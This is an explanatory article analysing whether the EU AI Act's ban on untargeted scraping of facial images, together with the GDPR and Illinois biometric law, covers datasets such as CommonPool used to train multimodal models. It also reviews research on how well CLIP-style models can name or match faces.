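# Whether bans on scraping facial images apply to web-scale training of multimodal AI models

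## How faces enter training data, and which laws restrict collecting them

Several laws restrict the mass collection of facial images from the internet. The most direct is Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, meaning the automated collection of as many images as possible without targeting particular people. The best-known example is Clearview AI, a US company that sells law enforcement and national security agencies searches of billions of scraped faces. Developers of multimodal models, which take in or produce both text and images, also collect billions of pictures from the web, many of which show people. Whether the same laws apply to these developers depends on how each law defines what it restricts and how developers process photographs for training.

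### From a web page to a model

Companies often keep their training data secret, so the clearest view of how it is assembled comes from a public dataset. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues released CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images paired with their captions, in *DATACOMP* (2023). Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) and divided its construction into six steps: gathering, extraction, download, filtering, deduplication and release.

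Suppose that in 2016 a woman posts a holiday photograph of herself on her blog. In the alternative text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, she types her first name and the name of a beach. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, saves the page. Years later, the CommonPool curators search Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extract every image address that has non-empty alternative text. After they remove duplicates, 88 billion pairs of addresses and text remain, including hers. The curators have not yet downloaded the photograph itself.

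The curators then try to download about 40 billion of the 88 billion images and succeed with 16.8 billion, shrinking each so that its longer side has at most 512 pixels. One program scores the captions for obscenity, threats and similar content, and another scores the images for sexual content. Together they remove about 19 per cent, which leaves 13.6 billion. A face detector called SCRFD also draws a box around each face it finds, and the curators store the coordinates, but no filter selects for or against faces.

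In the deduplication step, the curators remove only near-copies of pictures in the test sets on which they later grade models, about 3 per cent of the downloads. They do not remove copies of a photograph within the pool, so if a friend reposted the beach picture on another site, it can go in twice. The curators then draw 12.8 billion pairs at random from the 13.1 billion that remain. Overall, roughly one in seven of the original 88 billion pairs ends up in CommonPool.

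The release is a table that lists each image's address, caption, dimensions, hash (a short fingerprint of the file), face boxes and some numerical features, but does not include the images. Anyone who wants them runs a script that downloads them from the listed addresses, so every user of CommonPool repeats the scraping. The script blurs detected faces unless the user switches that option off, but the detector misses some faces. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the addresses in their sample no longer yielded an image. If the woman deletes her photograph and no copy exists elsewhere, later users cannot download it, but earlier users still have it, and its address and caption stay in the table.

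In the last step, Gadre and colleagues used their data to train models of the same type as CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. These models have an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn each picture or text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. The training program takes a batch of pairs, 4,096 at a time in one of the standard configurations, and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding is more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of the other captions. The woman's face affects training only to the extent that it helps distinguish her caption from the other 4,095. When a caption gives a name, though, the program trains the encoders on the face and the name together. In a random subset of 12.8 million pairs, Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 that mention a celebrity by name.

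In 100,000 randomly chosen samples from CommonPool, the SCRFD face detector found at least one face in about 25,000, and Amazon's commercial detector did so in about 19,000. At those rates, the detectors would find faces in roughly 2.4 to 3.2 billion pictures across the whole of CommonPool, including some drawings mistaken for people. The web crawl picked up these pictures because people post pictures of people online, not because the curators looked for them.

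### How face recognition works

A face recognition system also begins by finding faces. *CipherFace*, a paper on encrypted face recognition, sets out the usual four stages (*CipherFace*, 2025).

Detection locates the face, and alignment rotates and scales it to a standard position. In the representation step, a neural network converts the aligned face into a face template, and verification compares two templates. A template is also an embedding, but its network is trained for a different purpose, which is to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, whatever the lighting or background.

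The comparison yields a similarity score s, usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and the operator sets a threshold μ. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) defines the two main uses in these terms:

- **Verification (one-to-one).** The system receives a picture I and a claimed identity ID, and accepts the claim if s(I, ID) > μ. A passport gate works this way.
- **Identification (one-to-many).** The system receives only the picture. It compares the picture with every identity in a gallery of stored templates and takes the highest score. If that score exceeds μ, it returns the identity; otherwise it returns "not recognised".

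A higher threshold lets through fewer strangers but rejects more genuine matches. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), modern systems can miss fewer than 1 per cent of genuine matches while wrongly matching fewer than one pair of strangers in a million, on images typical of government use. In identification, however, every entry in the gallery is another chance of error. At one false match per million comparisons, a search through three billion templates would return about 3,000 strangers on average. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification for the same level of security.

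Computing a template also takes far longer than comparing two. For VGG-Face, a widely used model, *CipherFace* reports that detecting, aligning and representing a face takes about 1.2 seconds, after which more than 800 comparisons can be made per second. Anyone who wants to search a large collection quickly therefore has good reason to compute the templates in advance and store them.

### Where the two pipelines part

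The UK Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reproduces a lower tribunal's unusually detailed findings on how Clearview, a facial recognition company, collects images. Clearview's crawlers copy images from public web pages and record each one's web address, any accompanying text, its dimensions and a hash of the file. CommonPool's table records nearly the same details about each image. Clearview also runs a face detector, and since 2022 it has discarded images without faces.

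The resemblance ends when Clearview computes a template, which it calls a vector, for each face. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) reports that each vector has 512 data points. The company stores similar vectors near one another, which it calls indexing, so that a search can find likely matches efficiently. A customer uploads a photograph and receives up to 120 similar pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

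| Step | Recognition company (Clearview) | Model trainer (CommonPool) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crawlers copy images from public pages | A script downloads images from addresses in Common Crawl |
| Information kept with the image | Address, text, dimensions, file hash | Address, caption, dimensions, file hash |
| Purpose of face detection | Selecting pictures for the database | Blurring faces |
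| Pictures without faces | Discards them | Keeps them |
| Embedding | A template for each face | CLIP features for the whole picture |
| Use | Finding other pictures of the same person | Training a model on pixels and captions |

In 2021 the Canadian regulators put Clearview's database at over three billion images of faces, which is close to the upper estimate for CommonPool, so size does not distinguish the two. A clearer difference is that Clearview computes a template from each face and builds an index on those templates. The difference is not absolute, because CommonPool is published with a CLIP embedding for every picture. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, so its embedding of a much-photographed celebrity may well encode the face.

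### Three kinds of law

The EU ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, covers only scraping that creates or expands a facial recognition database. The presence of faces in a crawl therefore does not by itself determine whether the ban applies. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban covers steps that come before facial recognition itself, while a different provision deals with certain uses of the technology.

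The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and has no general exemption for material that is already public. Hong and colleagues conclude that it covers a photograph of a face on a personal blog. A developer subject to the GDPR then needs a legal basis to use the photograph, and stricter rules apply to biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. California and Oregon also have general privacy laws, but both exempt much publicly available information. Oregon requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes biometric data.

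The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. In October 2025, in a case about Clearview AI, the UK's Upper Tribunal read "monitoring" broadly enough to include automatically collecting and sorting data for later profiling, even if another organisation does the profiling. In December, Clearview received permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A developer that trains a general model has a better argument than Clearview that it profiles nobody, but offering the finished model to people in the EU may still bring the developer within the law.

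These rules may change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

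The third group is biometric consent statutes, the most important of which is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to obtain consent before collecting any of a list of biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Clearview's conduct after a May 2022 settlement in Illinois illustrates the act's practical effect. The company blocked searches of photographs geolocated in the state and decided to stop collecting face vectors from images whose metadata pointed there or from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses.

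A developer may collect faces only because they appear on the web, compute no face templates, and not try to identify anyone. Whether each law still applies depends on a different part of the pipeline. Under the EU ban, the main issue is whether the dataset, or something made from it, counts as a facial recognition database. Under the GDPR, the photographs are very probably personal data from the moment of download, and the harder issue is whether any later processing makes them biometric data. In Illinois, much depends on whether some step amounts to a scan of face geometry. Face detection might, which is awkward because a developer who wants to blur faces for privacy must first run a program that finds them.

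## What the EU ban forbids, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV. The ban concerns the system that builds the database and does not mention training a model on faces. Recital 43, in the act's preamble, justifies the ban on the grounds that such scraping adds to the "feeling of mass surveillance" and risks serious violations of fundamental rights, including privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that law enforcement has no exception here, although it has one under the separate ban on live facial recognition in public places.

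The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which covers the ban in paragraphs 222 to 238. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, a summary from the University of Trento. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also calls for a case-by-case assessment. Regulators still rely on the guidelines. For example, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its public overview, *Prohibited practices*, on them.

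The European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. AI tools for untargeted scraping fill the database.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

Suppose that in 2026 a company in the EU wants to train a commercial multimodal model, and it collects and filters web images the way CommonPool's curators did.

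### Untargeted collection from the internet

The company clearly meets the fourth condition, and it cannot defend itself by saying that people chose to publish their pictures. The European Commission points out in paragraph 232 that people who post photographs of themselves on social media have not agreed to their inclusion in a facial recognition database. The same must be true of the woman who put her beach photograph on a blog.

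The guidelines compare untargeted collection to a "vacuum cleaner", and a search for every image with alternative text fits that description. The company would have a weak argument that it does not scrape "facial images" because it collects pictures of everything. Its collection still includes faces, and accepting the argument would let a scraper escape the ban by collecting more. The argument has some support in the European Commission's worked example, in which the scraper detects human faces and collects the images that contain them.

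Many crawler operators obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. Under paragraph 228, obeying it does not affect whether scraping counts as untargeted. A crawler that skips sites that object still collects indiscriminately from all the others. The Bundesnetzagentur repeats this point, though obeying robots.txt may count in a developer's favour under other laws.

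Scraping is targeted when the operator tells the tool to collect only the faces of specific individuals or of a group defined in advance. The European Commission's examples are searches for one criminal and for victims whom traffickers advertise on social media. A search engine that takes one person's picture and looks for the same face online also counts as targeted, and the Commission doubts that the results would form a database. If a system combines targeted and untargeted searches, the ban covers the untargeted part.

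Under paragraph 230, the ban applies to a series of targeted scrapes if the end result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping from the outset. A company that scraped footballers in January, nurses in February and residents of Lyon in March could not escape the ban merely by claiming that each scrape targeted a defined group. This matters to model developers because they often fill gaps in their data by subject, for example by collecting more pictures of weddings or operating theatres. They could not defend a series of such crawls as targeted just because each had a theme. But the rule concerns only how a developer selects images, and does not make a training set a recognition database.

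### Whether AI does the scraping

The ban applies only if an AI system is involved in the scraping (paragraph 234). Article 3(1) of the act essentially defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A simple crawler that follows links and copies files by fixed rules probably does not qualify. The filters applied afterwards probably do, because they are learned models that score captions and images, and the neural network that finds faces probably does too.

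The company could argue that scraping ends when a file reaches its servers, and that what the filters do afterwards is data cleaning. But the European Commission defines scraping broadly, as automatic extraction by crawlers, bots "or other means", and in its worked example treats face detection as part of the scraper. The company's argument is stronger for a face detector that only records where faces are, as CommonPool's did, than for a filter that decides which pictures to keep. It is weaker still if a learned model chooses which pages the crawler visits.

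The article's wording also supports the broader view. It requires an AI system that creates or expands the database, with scraping as the means. If a recognition company copied photographs with a simple crawler and then ran a neural network over them to compute face templates, the network would be creating the database. It would be odd if the company escaped the ban because its crawler didn't use AI. A model developer would therefore be unwise to rely on this condition alone.

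### Which acts count, and when

A company that builds its own tools easily meets the first condition, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. In the article, the words "for this specific purpose" apply only to putting into service, but the European Commission also applies them to placing on the market (paragraph 225). On that reading, if a customer uses a general-purpose crawler to build a recognition database, the customer breaks the ban, not the firm that sold the crawler.

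A developer that crawls from a data centre in the United States can more easily argue that the ban does not apply. The act applies to companies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, or if people in the EU use the system's output. The immediate output of a scraping system is a dataset, which may never leave the United States. Offering the finished model in Europe does not place the crawler on the European market, and the guidelines do not address whether the model counts as output of the system that gathered its data.

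The company might also invoke the research exemption in Article 2(8), under which the act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. Collecting data for an unreleased model looks like development, but the ban is on the system that scrapes, and the company's crawler and filters are already in service by the time it runs them across the web. Article 2(8) is therefore better read as protecting experiments with a scraper more securely than it protects large-scale use of one.

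A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An academic group could rely on it, but a company training a commercial model could not. The European Commission says exempt research must still comply with data protection law. Publishing the scraper under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the ban, because the open-source exemption excludes prohibited practices.

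The ban has applied only since 2 February 2025, so it does not cover databases built before then unless someone has since expanded them through AI-enabled untargeted scraping. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap here, since police could go on using an older database. This limit on the ban may protect old training sets less than it appears to. CommonPool dates from 2023, but anyone who runs its download script today is scraping images after the ban took effect. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover a company that kept its own copy from 2023 and now computed face templates from it, because the scraping came before the ban and the recognition database after it.

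### Capability and use

The remaining condition is a facial recognition database, and an ordinary training crawl usually fails to meet it. In paragraph 226, the European Commission defines a database as any collection of data "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". In a facial recognition database, a computer can compare a face from a picture or video frame with the stored faces to check for a likely match. The database may be temporary or decentralised.

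CommonPool's table is certainly organised for retrieval, and anyone can search its captions for a first name or a beach. Searching it by face is another matter, because it contains no face templates. (The CLIP embeddings published with it complicate this, since they also allow searches by image.)

The guidelines contain two tests for deciding whether such a collection is covered. According to paragraph 226, recognition need not be the database's only purpose, and "it is sufficient that the database can be used for facial recognition". According to paragraph 234, databases of facial images that are "not used for the recognition of persons" are outside the ban. The European Commission's example is a database for training or testing AI models, "where the persons are not identified". Paragraph 226 thus looks to what someone could do with the database, and paragraph 234 to what people actually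 do with it. The two tests usually agree, but they can come apart:

| Collection | Can someone match a face against it now? | Does anyone use it to recognise people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognition company's index of face templates | Yes | Yes | Inside the ban on both tests |
| Photographs and captions stored for training, without templates | No | No | Outside on both tests |
| A searchable index of templates that a developer uses only to balance its training data | Yes | No | Inside under paragraph 226, outside under paragraph 234 |

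The last case could easily arise. A developer may worry that its model will memorise people who appear thousands of times in the data. To limit the number of pictures per person, the developer computes a template for each face, groups similar templates and deletes the surplus pictures. It never learns anyone's name, but while the index of templates exists, any employee with access could submit a stranger's photograph and retrieve more pictures of that person, with their captions and web addresses.

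The phrase "can be used" in paragraph 226 makes most sense if it refers to what someone can do with a collection as it stands, without first building a face index. Anyone with a face recognition model and enough computers can turn a large set of photographs into a recognition database. If that potential were enough, every web crawl that contained faces would count as one, and the exclusion for training sets would exclude almost nothing. The definition of a database also supports this reading, because it requires a collection already organised for rapid search.

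The case of the developer with the balancing index is still unresolved. The two paragraphs could be reconciled by applying paragraph 226 to databases that have recognition as one of several purposes, and paragraph 234 to databases that nobody uses for recognition. The developer's index would then fall outside the ban. The European Commission also writes, in paragraph 57, that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. But under this reading, a recognition company could build a complete index and call it a training set until it found customers. Recital 43 also weighs against this reading, since the existence of the index may make people feel watched even if nobody has searched it yet. The Bundesnetzagentur repeats the capability test in its overview but leaves out the exclusion for training sets. A developer that keeps a searchable index of faces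 is therefore relying on one sentence in a non-binding document, while a developer that computes no templates has a good argument under either test.

### What "not identified" means

The exclusion for training sets is unclear because the European Commission does not explain who must refrain from identifying people, or at what stage. This condition could apply to the contents of the dataset. The exclusion would then not cover all of CommonPool, because some web captions name the person in the picture.

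The phrase could instead refer to what the developer does with the data. Training would then qualify as long as nobody used the collection to look anyone up. This reading fits the sentence best, since the sentence is about how people use a database. The law firm Freshfields stays close to the original wording in its summary, which says the ban does not apply to databases used solely for training or testing, provided that the individuals in the images are not identified.

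A third possibility is that the finished system must not identify people. BioDiritto summarises the exclusion as covering datasets used only to train or test systems that do not identify real people. CMS, another law firm, seems to take a similar view. Its *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives, as an example of a banned practice, AI companies collecting millions of social media photographs without consent to train facial recognition models.

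The CMS example goes further than the article, because a company can train a face recognition network on photographs and then delete them, and there need not be a database to match faces against until a customer enrols people. The Bundesnetzagentur also gives the broad example of a tool that indiscriminately extracts faces from social media to create "a facial database with several billion images". Taken literally, that would include a training set made up of faces. In its fuller explanation, however, the regulator says the ban requires a facial recognition database, as the article does. Both examples are short and appear in summaries, without an argument for extending the ban to training. Still, they show that a cautious lawyer or regulator might not assume training is excluded.

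### Models that invent people and models that name them

Paragraph 235 of the European Commission's guidelines comes closest to addressing web-scale training. The Commission says there that the ban does not apply to AI systems that harvest large amounts of facial images from the internet to build models that generate pictures of fictitious people, because these systems "would not result in the recognition of real persons". Their image collections can be as large and indiscriminate as a facial recognition company's.

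This reason does not extend to every multimodal model. If a user can show a model a photograph of a stranger and get the right name, the system results in the recognition of a real person. The ban still applies only if the developer has created or expanded a database against which someone can match faces. But the developer of such a model cannot rely on paragraph 235, so it depends more on arguing that neither its training data nor its model is such a database.

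If the exclusion in paragraph 234 also depended on what the finished system can do, a developer might learn only after training, months after the crawl, that its model can name people. Two companies could train on the same data, and only one would have broken the law, because its model had memorised more faces or because the company had not trained it to refuse to name people. It is hard to see how a company could comply with a ban on collecting images if compliance depended on events so long after the collection. This is a good reason to judge the database by how the developer organises and uses it, and to leave the model's behaviour to other rules. The opposing argument is that the Commission's explanation in paragraph 235 focuses on results, and that people a chatbot can name have lost much the same anonymity as people in a recognition company's index.

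The exemption in the European Commission's guidelines mentions only fictitious persons, but some image generators can draw a named politician just as readily. The Commission's reason still seems to hold for them, since drawing someone from a name is not the same as recognising someone from a face. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this part of the guidelines may not account for increasingly sophisticated deepfakes, and points out that copyright and data protection law can still apply to the collection of the images.

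### What customers do with a general-purpose system

The ban can also affect a developer through its customers. A customer could direct a multimodal model with web access to visit profile pages, save every face and organise the results into a searchable index. That customer would be using an AI system to create a facial recognition database, regardless of how the developer obtained its training data.

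The prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems as well as single-purpose ones. In paragraph 40, the European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited manner, and to build in safeguards where these are feasible and proportionate. It expects less of providers under bans tied to a very specific purpose, among which it counts the ban on scraping facial images. For these bans, a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and on terms of use that exclude the practice. The provider should act if it learns that a customer is breaking those terms, but it need not monitor everything its customers do. Customers must not bypass the safeguards.

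A customer who uploads a single photograph and asks who it shows has not created a database. Identifying someone is a separate act, and the AI Act and other EU laws have their own rules for it.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the ban on face scraping kept its original wording.

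Article 5(1a) sets an explicit test of capability for the new bans. A provider breaks them if it intends its system to generate the forbidden material. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A customer breaks them only by using the system to generate such material.

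Lawmakers did not extend this test to face scraping. A developer could argue that lawmakers write a capability test when they want one, so paragraph 226 of the guidelines should not add one to the scraping ban. But the test in Article 5(1a) narrows the new bans, which would otherwise cover any system that generates the forbidden images, whatever the provider intended. That weakens the argument, because the test's absence from the scraping ban could equally mean that a company with a searchable face database cannot defend itself by pointing to good safeguards. The test is more useful as a model for interpreting the scraping ban. If a court applied the words "without requiring significant technical modification" to databases, the ban would probably cover a ready-made index of templates but not an unindexed collection of photographs.

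### Enforcement and fines

The same amendments changed who enforces the act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. It would therefore normally handle a complaint that a developer's own chatbot helps people build face databases, while national authorities would supervise most business customers. A scraper with a few learned filters is not usually built on a general-purpose model, so a complaint about the training crawl would more likely go to a national authority, unless the scraper formed part of such a platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and order a company to preserve its data, powers that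 could matter a good deal in the cases it handles because developers often keep their training data secret.

Breaking the ban carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. Jarovsky (2026) explains this rule for smaller firms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, which discusses the new bans that carry the same maximum.

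## Whether multimodal models can identify people from their faces

The European Commission's reason for exempting generators of fictitious people does not cover models that recognise real people, so it matters whether multimodal models can identify people from their faces.

Identifying someone can mean several things. Suppose a passenger on a train photographs the woman who once posted the beach picture, and uploads the photo to a chatbot. The chatbot might name her from memory, if its training data linked her face to her name. If the passenger also uploads the beach picture, the chatbot might match her face in the two pictures without being able to name her. It might also read her name off a conference badge, or send the photo to a face search service and pass on the result. A model can do one of these things well and fail at the others.

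### Naming a face from memory

OpenAI tested whether CLIP could name celebrities when it published the model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used about 8,000 celebrity photographs and lists of candidate names. The method needs no face detector, face template or gallery of known faces. The tester writes a caption for each candidate, such as "a photo of Lionel Messi", and compares the captions' embeddings with the photograph's. If v is the photograph's embedding and t_k is the embedding of the caption with the k-th name, the answer is the name with the highest cosine similarity:

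answer = the name k for which cos(v, t_k) is largest

The best version of CLIP chose the right name for a face 59.2 per cent of the time from 100 names, 43.3 per cent from 1,000 and 42.2 per cent from 2,000. Random guessing would have scored 1, 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. CLIP had learned the names from web captions, without being trained on a set of labelled faces for this purpose. Radford and colleagues noted that it was not competitive with commercial products such as Google's Celebrity Recognition. They also predicted that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to link the face to the name.

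CLIP scored much higher in a more recent test. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) gave it photographs of celebrities and a list of 500 names, and it chose the right name 88.7 per cent of the time. Two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, scored 70.1 and 47.0 per cent. Rubab and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than OpenAI's best, so the improvement since 2021 did not come from a better model. But they averaged several captions per name and corrected for a known offset between picture and text embeddings. Their celebrities may also have been more famous, and scores of this kind depend heavily on which people the testers choose.

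These results also depend on the right answer being on the list. In a harder version of the test, Rubab and colleagues listed only half of the people in the photographs, so CLIP had to name the listed people and reject the others. It correctly named 55.5 per cent of the listed people when the threshold was set to wrongly accept 1 per cent of unlisted people, and 83.7 per cent when it was set to wrongly accept 10 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant to identifying people on a train, where almost nobody is famous.

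### Testing whether someone was in the training data

If CLIP picks a person's name out of a thousand, the likeliest explanation is that it saw the name and the face together in training. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, turned this into a test, which they call an identity inference attack. The tester needs a person's name, some photographs and access to the model, but not to its internals. The test has four steps:

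1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one.
2. Write 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by a name, and let CLIP choose a name for every photograph under every template.
3. For each template, take the name that CLIP chose most often across the photographs.
4. Count the templates for which this name is the real one. If the count S is at least a threshold τ, conclude that the person was in the training data.

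Hintersdorf and colleagues set τ to 1, so one successful template was enough to pass. This makes the test easier to pass than one that asks a model to name a person from a single photograph.

Hintersdorf and colleagues first tried the test on three CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. To avoid making the task too easy, they used only people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. The test detected more than 69 per cent of the people who were in the data and never flagged anyone who was not. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because they had found only eight suitable celebrities who were absent from LAION-400M. Even most of the European actors chosen because they were little known to English-speaking audiences were in it.

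Their second experiment was better controlled. They took a smaller dataset of 2.8 million pairs, whose captions had generic words such as "actor" in place of names, and used face recognition to check which celebrities already appeared in it. They then added named pictures of 100 celebrities, left out 100 others, and trained 18 models with between 1 and 75 pictures per person. With 75 pictures of each person, the test detected over 95 per cent of the included people and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the others. With ten, it detected about two thirds of the included people. With only one, it still detected 24.9 per cent of them in one of the models.

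In the largest LAION model, the test detected three in five of the people with 25 to 50 pictures among the 400 million. Each person's pictures made up only one in 8 to 16 million, a far smaller share than ten in 2.8 million, yet the detection rate was similar. The number of pictures may therefore matter more than their share of the data, although the LAION model was also larger and much better trained. If so, a bigger crawl may expose people more by collecting more pictures of them, and diluting those pictures among others does not protect them.

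### Celebrities and everyone else

The CommonPool audit suggests roughly how many pictures of each well-known person a web crawl contains. Hong and colleagues searched a random subset of 12.8 million image-text pairs for the names of about 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. They found about 113,000 matching pairs containing 45,829 of these names, an average of about 2.5 pairs per name found. The subset is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the full dataset should contain about 113 million such pairs, or roughly 2,500 per name.

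The average of 2,500 pairs per person is far more than the 25 to 50 pictures at which most people in LAION-400M became detectable, but few celebrities are likely to be near that average. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's, followed by those of other American politicians, athletes, musicians and authors. In an invented example that fits the totals, if the 1,000 most famous people accounted for 60,000 of the 113,000 pairs, each would have about 60 pairs in the subset and 60,000 in the full dataset. The remaining 44,829 people would share 53,000 pairs, which is about 1.2 each, or 1,200 in the full dataset.

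For someone whose name appeared once in the subset, the estimate of 1,000 is rough, because one appearance in a thousandth of the data is statistically compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,600 in the full dataset. The audit also counted names rather than faces. A caption that mentions Trump may accompany a picture of a building, and some of the names came from text inside the pictures, such as headlines. Training on CommonPool in its default form would further weaken the link between names and faces, since the download script blurs most faces.

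Rubab and colleagues measured how a model's ability to name people depends on how often they appear on the web. They estimated that frequency roughly by counting the photographs of each person in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs of people in the news.

| Photographs of the person in the collection | Share that CLIP named correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
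| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% |

The rate rises steadily, with no threshold below which people are safe. But even people with only one photograph in this collection had usually been in the news and may have had many more pictures elsewhere, so the rate for private individuals would probably be below 16 per cent.

CommonPool may hold one picture of the woman with the blog, or two if it includes her friend's copy, with only a first name in the caption. From these, a model could learn at most a weak association between her face and a name she shares with thousands of others. A full name would do more to identify her. Hong and colleagues found 142 pairs in their subset that link someone's full name to a religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 139 of the pictures show faces. Many of these people are public figures, but one is a high school student who had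 given a photograph to a news site for an article.

The evidence therefore suggests that models can name celebrities from memory and mostly cannot name private individuals. It is hardest to be confident about people in between, such as local councillors, academics and small-time streamers, who may have dozens of captioned photographs online without being famous.

### Judging whether two photographs show the same person

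Face verification does not require a model to have seen the person before, so in principle it could work as well for private individuals as for celebrities. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested 27 open models on the same pairs of photographs that researchers use to compare specialised recognition systems. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each pair showed the same person. Each test had 6,000 pairs, half of which did, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

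The best multimodal model was Qwen2-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares it with a specialised network trained on real faces.

| What the pairs test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Different poses (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Photographs 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.0% | 98.3% |
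| Average of all six tests | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Many of the other models scored almost exactly 50 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.6 per cent. A specialised network trained only on synthetic faces averaged 92.8 per cent, well ahead of every multimodal model. The advantage of recognition systems therefore seems to come mainly from training to tell people apart, for which exposure to billions of real faces with captions is a poor substitute.

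Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of the datasets' licences. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) included one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 90.0 per cent of pairs correctly on another set of faces. Three open models scored between 69.5 and 75.8 per cent. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 80.1 per cent for Asian women to 94.5 per cent for Black women and for White men, with 120 samples in each group. An earlier benchmark, *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), showed much room for improvement in two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that the benchmark's multiple-choice questions make its scores hard to compare with those of recognition systems.

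An accuracy of 90 per cent would be far too low for searching a large collection. The usual tests are too small to measure the low error rates that specialised systems achieve. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, points out that a system that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 10,000 would on average match fewer than one of the 3,000 such pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

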